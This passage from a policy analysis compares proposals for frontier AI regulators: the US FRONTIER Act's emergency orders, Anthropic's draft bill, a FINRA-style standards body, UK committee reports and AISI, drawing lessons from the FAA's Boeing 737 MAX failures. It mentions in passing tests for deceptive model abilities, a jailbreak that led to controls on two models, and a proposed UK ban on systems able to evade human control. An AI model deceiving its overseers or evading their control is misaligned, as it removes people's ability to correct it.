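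Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. In 2020 the Democratic majority on a House committee said the FAA had deferred too much to Boeing, and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after the company objected. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process and that the system was basically sound. But their compliance does not show that the process was adequate, and both reports recommended changes.

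The FAA also acted slowly when it had better evidence. After the first crash, it estimated that there might be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded the MAX before the FAA did. On 12 March, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The next day, President Trump announced the grounding, which the FAA attributed to new evidence.

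More freedom from ministers would have done little to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But Congress was partly to blame, because it had encouraged the FAA for years to delegate certification work to manufacturers, and it expanded delegation again in a law passed weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress changed direction. It required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

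### How much carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles aircraft manufacturing more than it resembles most of the fields in the statistical studies. A competition authority oversees thousands of companies and does not depend on any of them. Koop and Hanretty warn that capture is much more likely when a regulator covers a single sector. An AI regulator would cover a handful of developers that run most of the tests on their own models. It could have every legal protection from ministers and still approve a model because it did not know what to ask. The regulator would need enough engineers to repeat the most important tests itself, and developers would need to be required to report changes made after testing, since an outdated description of MCAS misled the FAA.

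An AI regulator might also have less time to build a reputation. In Cubbin and Stern's study, regulators needed more than ten years to gain the full benefit of their reputation, and central bank reforms took about as long to produce a 6% gain in credibility. An AI regulator might have to decide its most important cases in its first two years.

A regulator's success is hard to measure when disasters are rare. Suppose a good regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a poor one lets it reach 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the good regulator (0.99¹⁰) and about 82% under the poor one (0.98¹⁰). Such a decade would be very weak evidence about which kind a country had. Researchers could instead count near misses, check how often outside testers find dangers that the regulator missed, or ask experts to rate the regulator's reasoning.

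The effect of independence is also hard to separate from other differences between countries that grant it and countries that do not. Governments grant independence for their own reasons, such as the fear of losing power that Gilardi identified, so it is never assigned at random. A country that respects courts, pays officials well and tolerates criticism may regulate AI well under almost any statute, and countries without these habits may gain little by copying its statute. Comparing one country before and after a reform removes some of these differences, but a government that reforms its regulator often changes other policies too.

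*Trump v. Slaughter* may eventually provide better evidence. The Supreme Court weakened removal protection at many US agencies at once, for constitutional reasons unrelated to their performance. Researchers could compare how these agencies' decisions changed after the ruling with changes at agencies whose heads the President could already dismiss. The comparison would be imperfect because Trump began firing commissioners more than a year before the ruling, and agencies may have changed their behaviour in anticipation.

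None of the statistical studies isolates the effect of banning ministers from instructing a regulator in individual cases. They measure overall independence, turnover of leaders, or contact with politicians. They give fairly good reason to protect a regulator's head from political dismissal, but the case for a ban on instructions relies more on the legal and practical arguments. Drechsel could study informal pressure on the Federal Reserve only because archivists had kept presidents' schedules. Publishing ministers' communications with an AI regulator would likewise let later researchers check whether its decisions changed after a minister contacted it.

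## Proposals for frontier AI regulators compared

By early December 2026 neither Congress nor the UK Parliament had created a frontier AI safety regulator, though members of both had published plans for one. The plans differ most on who should be able to stop a model. The leading US bill gives that power to the Commerce Secretary, while a draft from Anthropic would require the government to ask a judge. Two committees of the UK Parliament would give that power to a new statutory regulator. Each plan also needs to specify who appoints and dismisses the regulator's head, who sets its policy, and who may intervene in a single case.

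### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "very large" developers, which in the previous three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each must hire a government-licensed private verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a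 cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

This test doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A verifier who estimated its benefits at $2 billion could pass it, while one who estimated them at $800 million would fail it. Although Congress would have chosen the principle, a private firm would make much of the value judgement about each model.

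#### The Under Secretary

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers, approve their methods, write the detailed rules and receive accident reports. The bill creates this position in one line of its definitions, under which the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. It sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal, and in US law the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the President appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

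According to the same post, an earlier draft gave most of this work to CAISI's director, along with $100 million a year for three years and freedom to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The new bill drops the money, the hiring powers and any mention of CAISI, yet gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write the main rules. An official with no staff might have to borrow experts from the Secretary's department or rely on the verifiers' own ideas about testing.

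Congress could try to give the Under Secretary removal protection, since *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether officials who work under a presidential appointee can have it.

The Under Secretary makes policy mainly through regulations, after publishing drafts for comment. The rulemaking section does not stop the Secretary from dictating their content, but it restricts changes to the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The Under Secretary can only raise these thresholds, and a change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. The Secretary therefore could not have the compute threshold lowered to catch a disfavoured company's new model.

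Raising the threshold could still help a favoured company. If one developer's largest model used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and its rivals' models used ten times as much, a new threshold of 2 × 10²⁶ would exempt only that developer. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that include the models that present catastrophic risk, which would give a court a standard for reviewing the choice. The one-way rule also has a drawback. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

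The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after an accident or a major change to a model, and can revoke a verifier's licence. Some grounds for revocation are factual, such as a misleading plan, but another is that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, and an official could say that of almost any method in this field. A Secretary who thought a verifier too strict could press the Under Secretary to use that ground, which could discourage other verifiers from being strict.

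#### Emergency orders

Only the Secretary can stop a model. Section 8 allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, and so could suspend a model that the government's testers thought safe.

Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer must have notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues a provisional order. The order needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and may choose the hearing officer. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary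 can't issue another on the same facts. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Breaking an order can cost a company $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

A federal court in Washington could review final orders, but it could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never examine whether the evidence justified it. The duty to publish would cover only final orders, though congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days.

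The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill a provisional order could have covered the whole episode, without a published decision or an ordinary court case. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June, because the order would have had to describe the acts that created the danger, any corrective action that would end it, and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary would also have had to allege a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, which a narrow jailbreak might not have posed.

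It is unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would have succeeded. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which supports this defence. But a separate exclusion for information that people can get elsewhere does not apply if the other source is also an AI model of this general kind.

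The requirement for technical evidence has a gap. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the Secretary "has published methods" that bear on it, so a Secretary who never published any methods would not need an assessment. A court could still cancel a final order as arbitrary, but by then the developer might have lost its model's most profitable weeks.

Section 8 also binds the President. Any federal official may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, and a developer can sue over any action that bypasses it. This would stop the government from using export controls as a substitute for an emergency power, provided it admits that it is acting because of such a risk. An official who instead cited foreign policy, or a cyber risk too small to count as catastrophic, could argue that the older laws still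 applied. The President can also dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so the section specifies which official signs an order but does not make that official independent.

A minister can also fail to act. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only "for consideration", and section 8 does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this arrangement because it draws on the industry's specialists and leaves the department to set licensing criteria and step in only when catastrophe is imminent. The arrangement works if the Secretary takes referrals seriously. Requiring the Secretary to publish a reasoned reply to each referral, with secret details removed, would make it harder to protect a favoured company by doing nothing.

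#### After the midterm elections

The bill was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand safety incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes would affect the Secretary's control of the Under Secretary or of emergency orders.

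Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so they would need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to move these powers away from his Commerce Secretary.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

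The two bills use a similar standard of danger but differ on whether a model stays in use before a judge reviews the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model goes offline first, and the developer may spend weeks trying to reach a judge. Anthropic's draft keeps the model in use until the government has persuaded a judge. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within a day in ordinary cases, so the delay might be short if the evidence was simple. But if the government needed a week to explain a complicated cyberattack, attackers could keep using the model during that week.

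A judge protects a company from the President more reliably than a Commerce Secretary whom the President can dismiss. But the draft would do far more to restrain a government that was too eager to suspend models than one that was too lenient, because the court could act only if the government asked it to.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after the suspension of its models in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for more than the draft's court power. In a November essay, he called for legislation with risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

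A compromise between the two bills would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, five days. The government could then respond to an attack within hours, and a developer could have its case heard in court without waiting for a final order.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Nguyen and colleagues describe the plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after the proposal,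 Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan on the same model that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

A rule can require developers to submit a model for evaluation before release without requiring the model to pass. Under such a rule, a developer might have to wait 30 days for a report but could still release the model if the report was alarming. If a bad report could block a release, the body would be a licensing authority, and Congress would have to decide who could appeal or overrule its decisions.

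Copying FINRA's structure would answer some of these questions. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. An AI version would also need a federal supervisor, and a White House that disliked a test could ask that supervisor to reject the test without contacting the standards body.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority on the board would be enough to keep the body independent of industry. They describe "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. They would give the evaluations to institutions with a record of public service, for example by pairing RAND, which does classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The two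 would probably notice different failures, but they would still need someone to settle their disagreements.

Nguyen and colleagues also question whether a pass would mean much, because a test result describes a model on one day, while developers keep changing their models and safeguards. They would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early evaluations as provisional. Certifying processes and monitoring makes favouritism harder to detect, because judging whether a company's monitoring is adequate leaves more room for opinion than comparing a score with a threshold.

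Nguyen and colleagues also expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and would reserve seats for allies. Foreign members might also make it riskier for the White House to give the body quiet instructions, since they could object or leave. But they could not see all of the American intelligence that the tests might use. The article lists five unresolved questions, but none covers whether the President or the supervising agency could tell the body how to treat a particular model.

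### Two committees of the UK Parliament

In the autumn of 2026, two committees of MPs or peers called for new AI laws and a statutory regulator, but they proposed quite different roles for ministers.

#### Ministers set the risk

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in UK safeguards, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, a legal right of access to models and a power to halt a release. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee proposes that ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose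 risks nobody could control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

This is the clearest example of the division between risk tolerance and risk assessment, but the committee's wording is broader than the summary. The government would decide which risks are acceptable "and the safeguards required to manage them". If "safeguards" means general requirements, such as a rule that every model must resist known jailbreaks, setting them is ordinary policy. If it also covers the safeguards for a particular model, ministers could block a release by demanding a filter that did not yet exist, or allow a release by declaring a weak filter sufficient. A bill would need to specify which meaning applies.

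Designation raises a similar problem. According to SCL, developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to prove their safety claims and give evaluators access, so whoever designates a system decides whether the regulator can examine it in depth. Because only a few frontier models exist, a minister with that power could single out one company or exempt another. Letting the regulator designate systems, under criteria that ministers publish in advance, would be closer to the committee's plan.

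The committee also wants Parliament, the public and companies to be able to find out who decides the limits, what evidence supports them, how to contest them, and who must respond when a developer exceeds them. A statute that covered all four points would be more open than any of the American proposals. Neither the report's summary nor SCL's account covers who would appoint or dismiss the regulator's head, or whether ministers could instruct it in a single case. Both give far more detail about tests, incident reports and access to models.

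The committee acknowledges that most of the strongest models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This limits what the regulator could do. An order to pause training would have little effect on a laboratory in California, though it could apply to work that a company did in London. A ban on release would stop lawful sales in Britain, but it would not stop a model from spreading if its weights were already public.

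#### The regulator sets policy

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, starts from harms such as discriminatory hiring software and facial recognition in public places. It calls for an AI Act and a new regulator covering every sector. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the regulator would approve high-risk systems before anyone could use them. It could also prohibit a launch, order a product off the market, publish mandatory codes of practice, punish breaches and order remedies for individuals.

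The committee describes this regulator as independent, and committee chair Alex Sobel said the regulator should "set policy" as well as monitor and enforce (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). That would give the regulator some of the powers the business committee would reserve for ministers. The two plans can be partly combined. Ministers could decide how much risk of mass casualties the country will accept, while the regulator writes the codes on discrimination and transparency. The plans would conflict if the regulator's code for frontier models were stricter than the ministers' limit.

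*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations and notes that the report contains no draft clauses. The committee prefers broad principles in the Act and details in codes that can change faster. Much of the regulator's policy would then be in the codes, so it matters whether ministers would have to approve them, as they do for Ofcom's online safety codes. The published summaries of the report do not specify this or the rules on appointment and dismissal.

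The report also recommends banning the development of very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. If Parliament wrote the ban into the Act, neither ministers nor the regulator could approve such a system. Someone would still have to decide whether a given model fell under the ban, and that could become the most important individual decision.

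A regulator that covers the whole economy might be harder for a few developers to capture, but it would have to divide its attention. If 500 complaints about hiring software arrived in the same month as a frontier model, the regulator might struggle to keep its best engineers working on the model.

### What AISI should become

The two committees, campaigners and the government all value AISI's testing, but disagree about its legal powers and its distance from ministers.

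ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its brief describes AISI as an "independent AI regulator" under the science and technology department. That could mean a body that the department only sponsors, or an office that takes orders from the minister. The Act would need clauses on instructions and dismissal to settle which.

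The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make AISI an independent arm's-length body outside government, with no regulatory role. AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and help outside organisations assess developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would put AISI on a statutory footing, alongside the new regulator it proposes, and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing. The business committee would also keep AISI separate from the regulator, as a centre of expertise that advises ministers.

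The practical argument for ControlAI's plan is that it would be faster, because the people who found a dangerous ability could order a pause themselves without first explaining their results to another body. AISI also already has the specialists, while a new regulator would have to hire its own from the same small pool.

However, developers now show AISI unreleased models by agreement, and they may share less with a body that can fine them. A legal duty to give access could secure the models and documents, but probably not the informal warnings that engineers give to people they trust. A single body would also have to judge the quality of its own tests when a developer appealed.

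Keeping AISI inside government has a different weakness under the business committee's plan, because ministers would set the country's risk limit using evidence from an office whose head they control. If a test showed that a popular model was more dangerous than expected, ministers would hear first and could ask for more work before anyone else saw the result. CAISI has reportedly already been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

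An Act could reduce this danger by requiring AISI to send each result to the regulator on the same day that ministers receive it, forbidding ministers to change AISI's conclusions, and protecting AISI's director from dismissal over a finding. AISI could then remain a scientific body while the regulator used its own legal powers to obtain the models. The Act should also require the regulator to explain in its published decision why it cleared any model that AISI thought too dangerous.

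### The UK government's position

The UK government that took office in July 2024 promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation on the most powerful models. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it said in January 2025 that it would shortly consult on binding rules and put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so even this plan might not have given AISI the power to compel them.

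No such bill had appeared by December 2026. When peers debated AI regulation in June, the minister pointed to a "regulating for growth" bill that would let businesses test new products under supervision (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). In a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said the government was examining whether its institutions needed to change and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for answering the human rights committee passed without any commitments. Governments normally have two months to reply to a committee, so an answer to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in January 2027.

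On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest reason for the delay. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his argument that a legal duty to allow independent tests could leave the UK without access to frontier models, and that having "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having companies and no regulation. The risk is real for a country that makes few such models itself. It is smaller if the UK asks for tests that developers already accept elsewhere, and a company that withdrew would lose a large market to its rivals. Reynolds's argument is also more about regulation in general than about a regulator's independence. If the UK imposes duties, a company deciding whether to stay may prefer a regulator with published rules to a minister who can change them quickly and informally.

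For now, ministers prefer international agreement. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. IBTimes UK reports that AISI will propose technical standards for those talks. AISI may therefore help write international rules before any Act defines its role in the UK.

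Backbenchers have tried to move faster. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several private members' bills, which rarely become law without the government's support. The 2025 version of another, from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, required the Secretary of State to set up an "AI Authority" by regulations, so the minister would have drafted most of the rules that kept the authority independent of ministers.

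### Canada and Germany

Canada came close to putting its AI regulator inside a ministry. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill from 2022, would have let the innovation minister name a senior official of the minister's department as AI and Data Commissioner. The minister could have delegated powers to the commissioner but would not have had to. The minister could also have ordered people to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

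Critics objected that the department would be regulating an industry it also had to promote, and that a commissioner who worked for the minister could hardly resist the minister's wishes. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have clarified and expanded the commissioner's role but kept the commissioner in the department. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the Prime Minister ended the parliamentary session. The FRONTIER Act repeats much of this design, since its Under Secretary also works for the minister who holds the power to stop a model. It adds deadlines, written reasons and court review, which would help a developer challenge a bad order but would not make the Under Secretary freer to disagree with the minister.

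Germany's government has a more selective plan for applying the EU's AI Act. It gives most supervision of AI products to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates energy and telecoms. An independent chamber inside the agency would supervise the sensitive uses, such as policing and migration, for which the Act sets its stricter standard of independence. The chamber would not supervise frontier models, which are the AI Office's job, but a frontier regulator could use the same structure. A ministry or a large existing agency could test models and write guidance, while a small independent chamber decided whether to suspend a model.

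Such a chamber would be quicker to create than a new regulator, and a government might find it easier to accept. Its weakness is that it would depend on its host agency. If the agency's management assigned only two engineers to a difficult case, the chamber might lack the evidence to make a good decision, even though it was free to decide as it saw fit. The Act would have to give it its own staff and the right to demand tests.

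### The proposals side by side

"Open" in the table marks a point that the proposal, or the published accounts of it, leaves unsettled. The table omits Germany's chamber because the chamber would not supervise frontier models.

| Proposal | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who sets policy | Who may intervene in one case | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce Secretary appoints; no protection in the clause that creates the post | Congress sets the test; Under Secretary writes the rules | Under Secretary can order assessments; Secretary can restrict a model | Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders |
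| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Open | Open | The government, by going to court | A judge, at the government's request |
| FINRA-style body (US) | Open; FINRA's board has a public majority | The body, probably with a federal supervisor's approval | Open | Open; taking part would become a condition of release |
| *Guardrails for growth* (UK) | Open | Ministers set acceptable risk | Open | New regulator |
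| Joint Committee on Human Rights (UK) | Open | Parliament sets bans; regulator writes codes | Open | New regulator |
| ControlAI's plan for AISI (UK) | Open | AISI sets safety standards; ministers' role open | Open | AISI, through its enforcement powers |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada, lapsed) | Minister names an official of the department | Cabinet and minister, by regulations | Minister | Minister, or the commissioner if the minister delegates the power |
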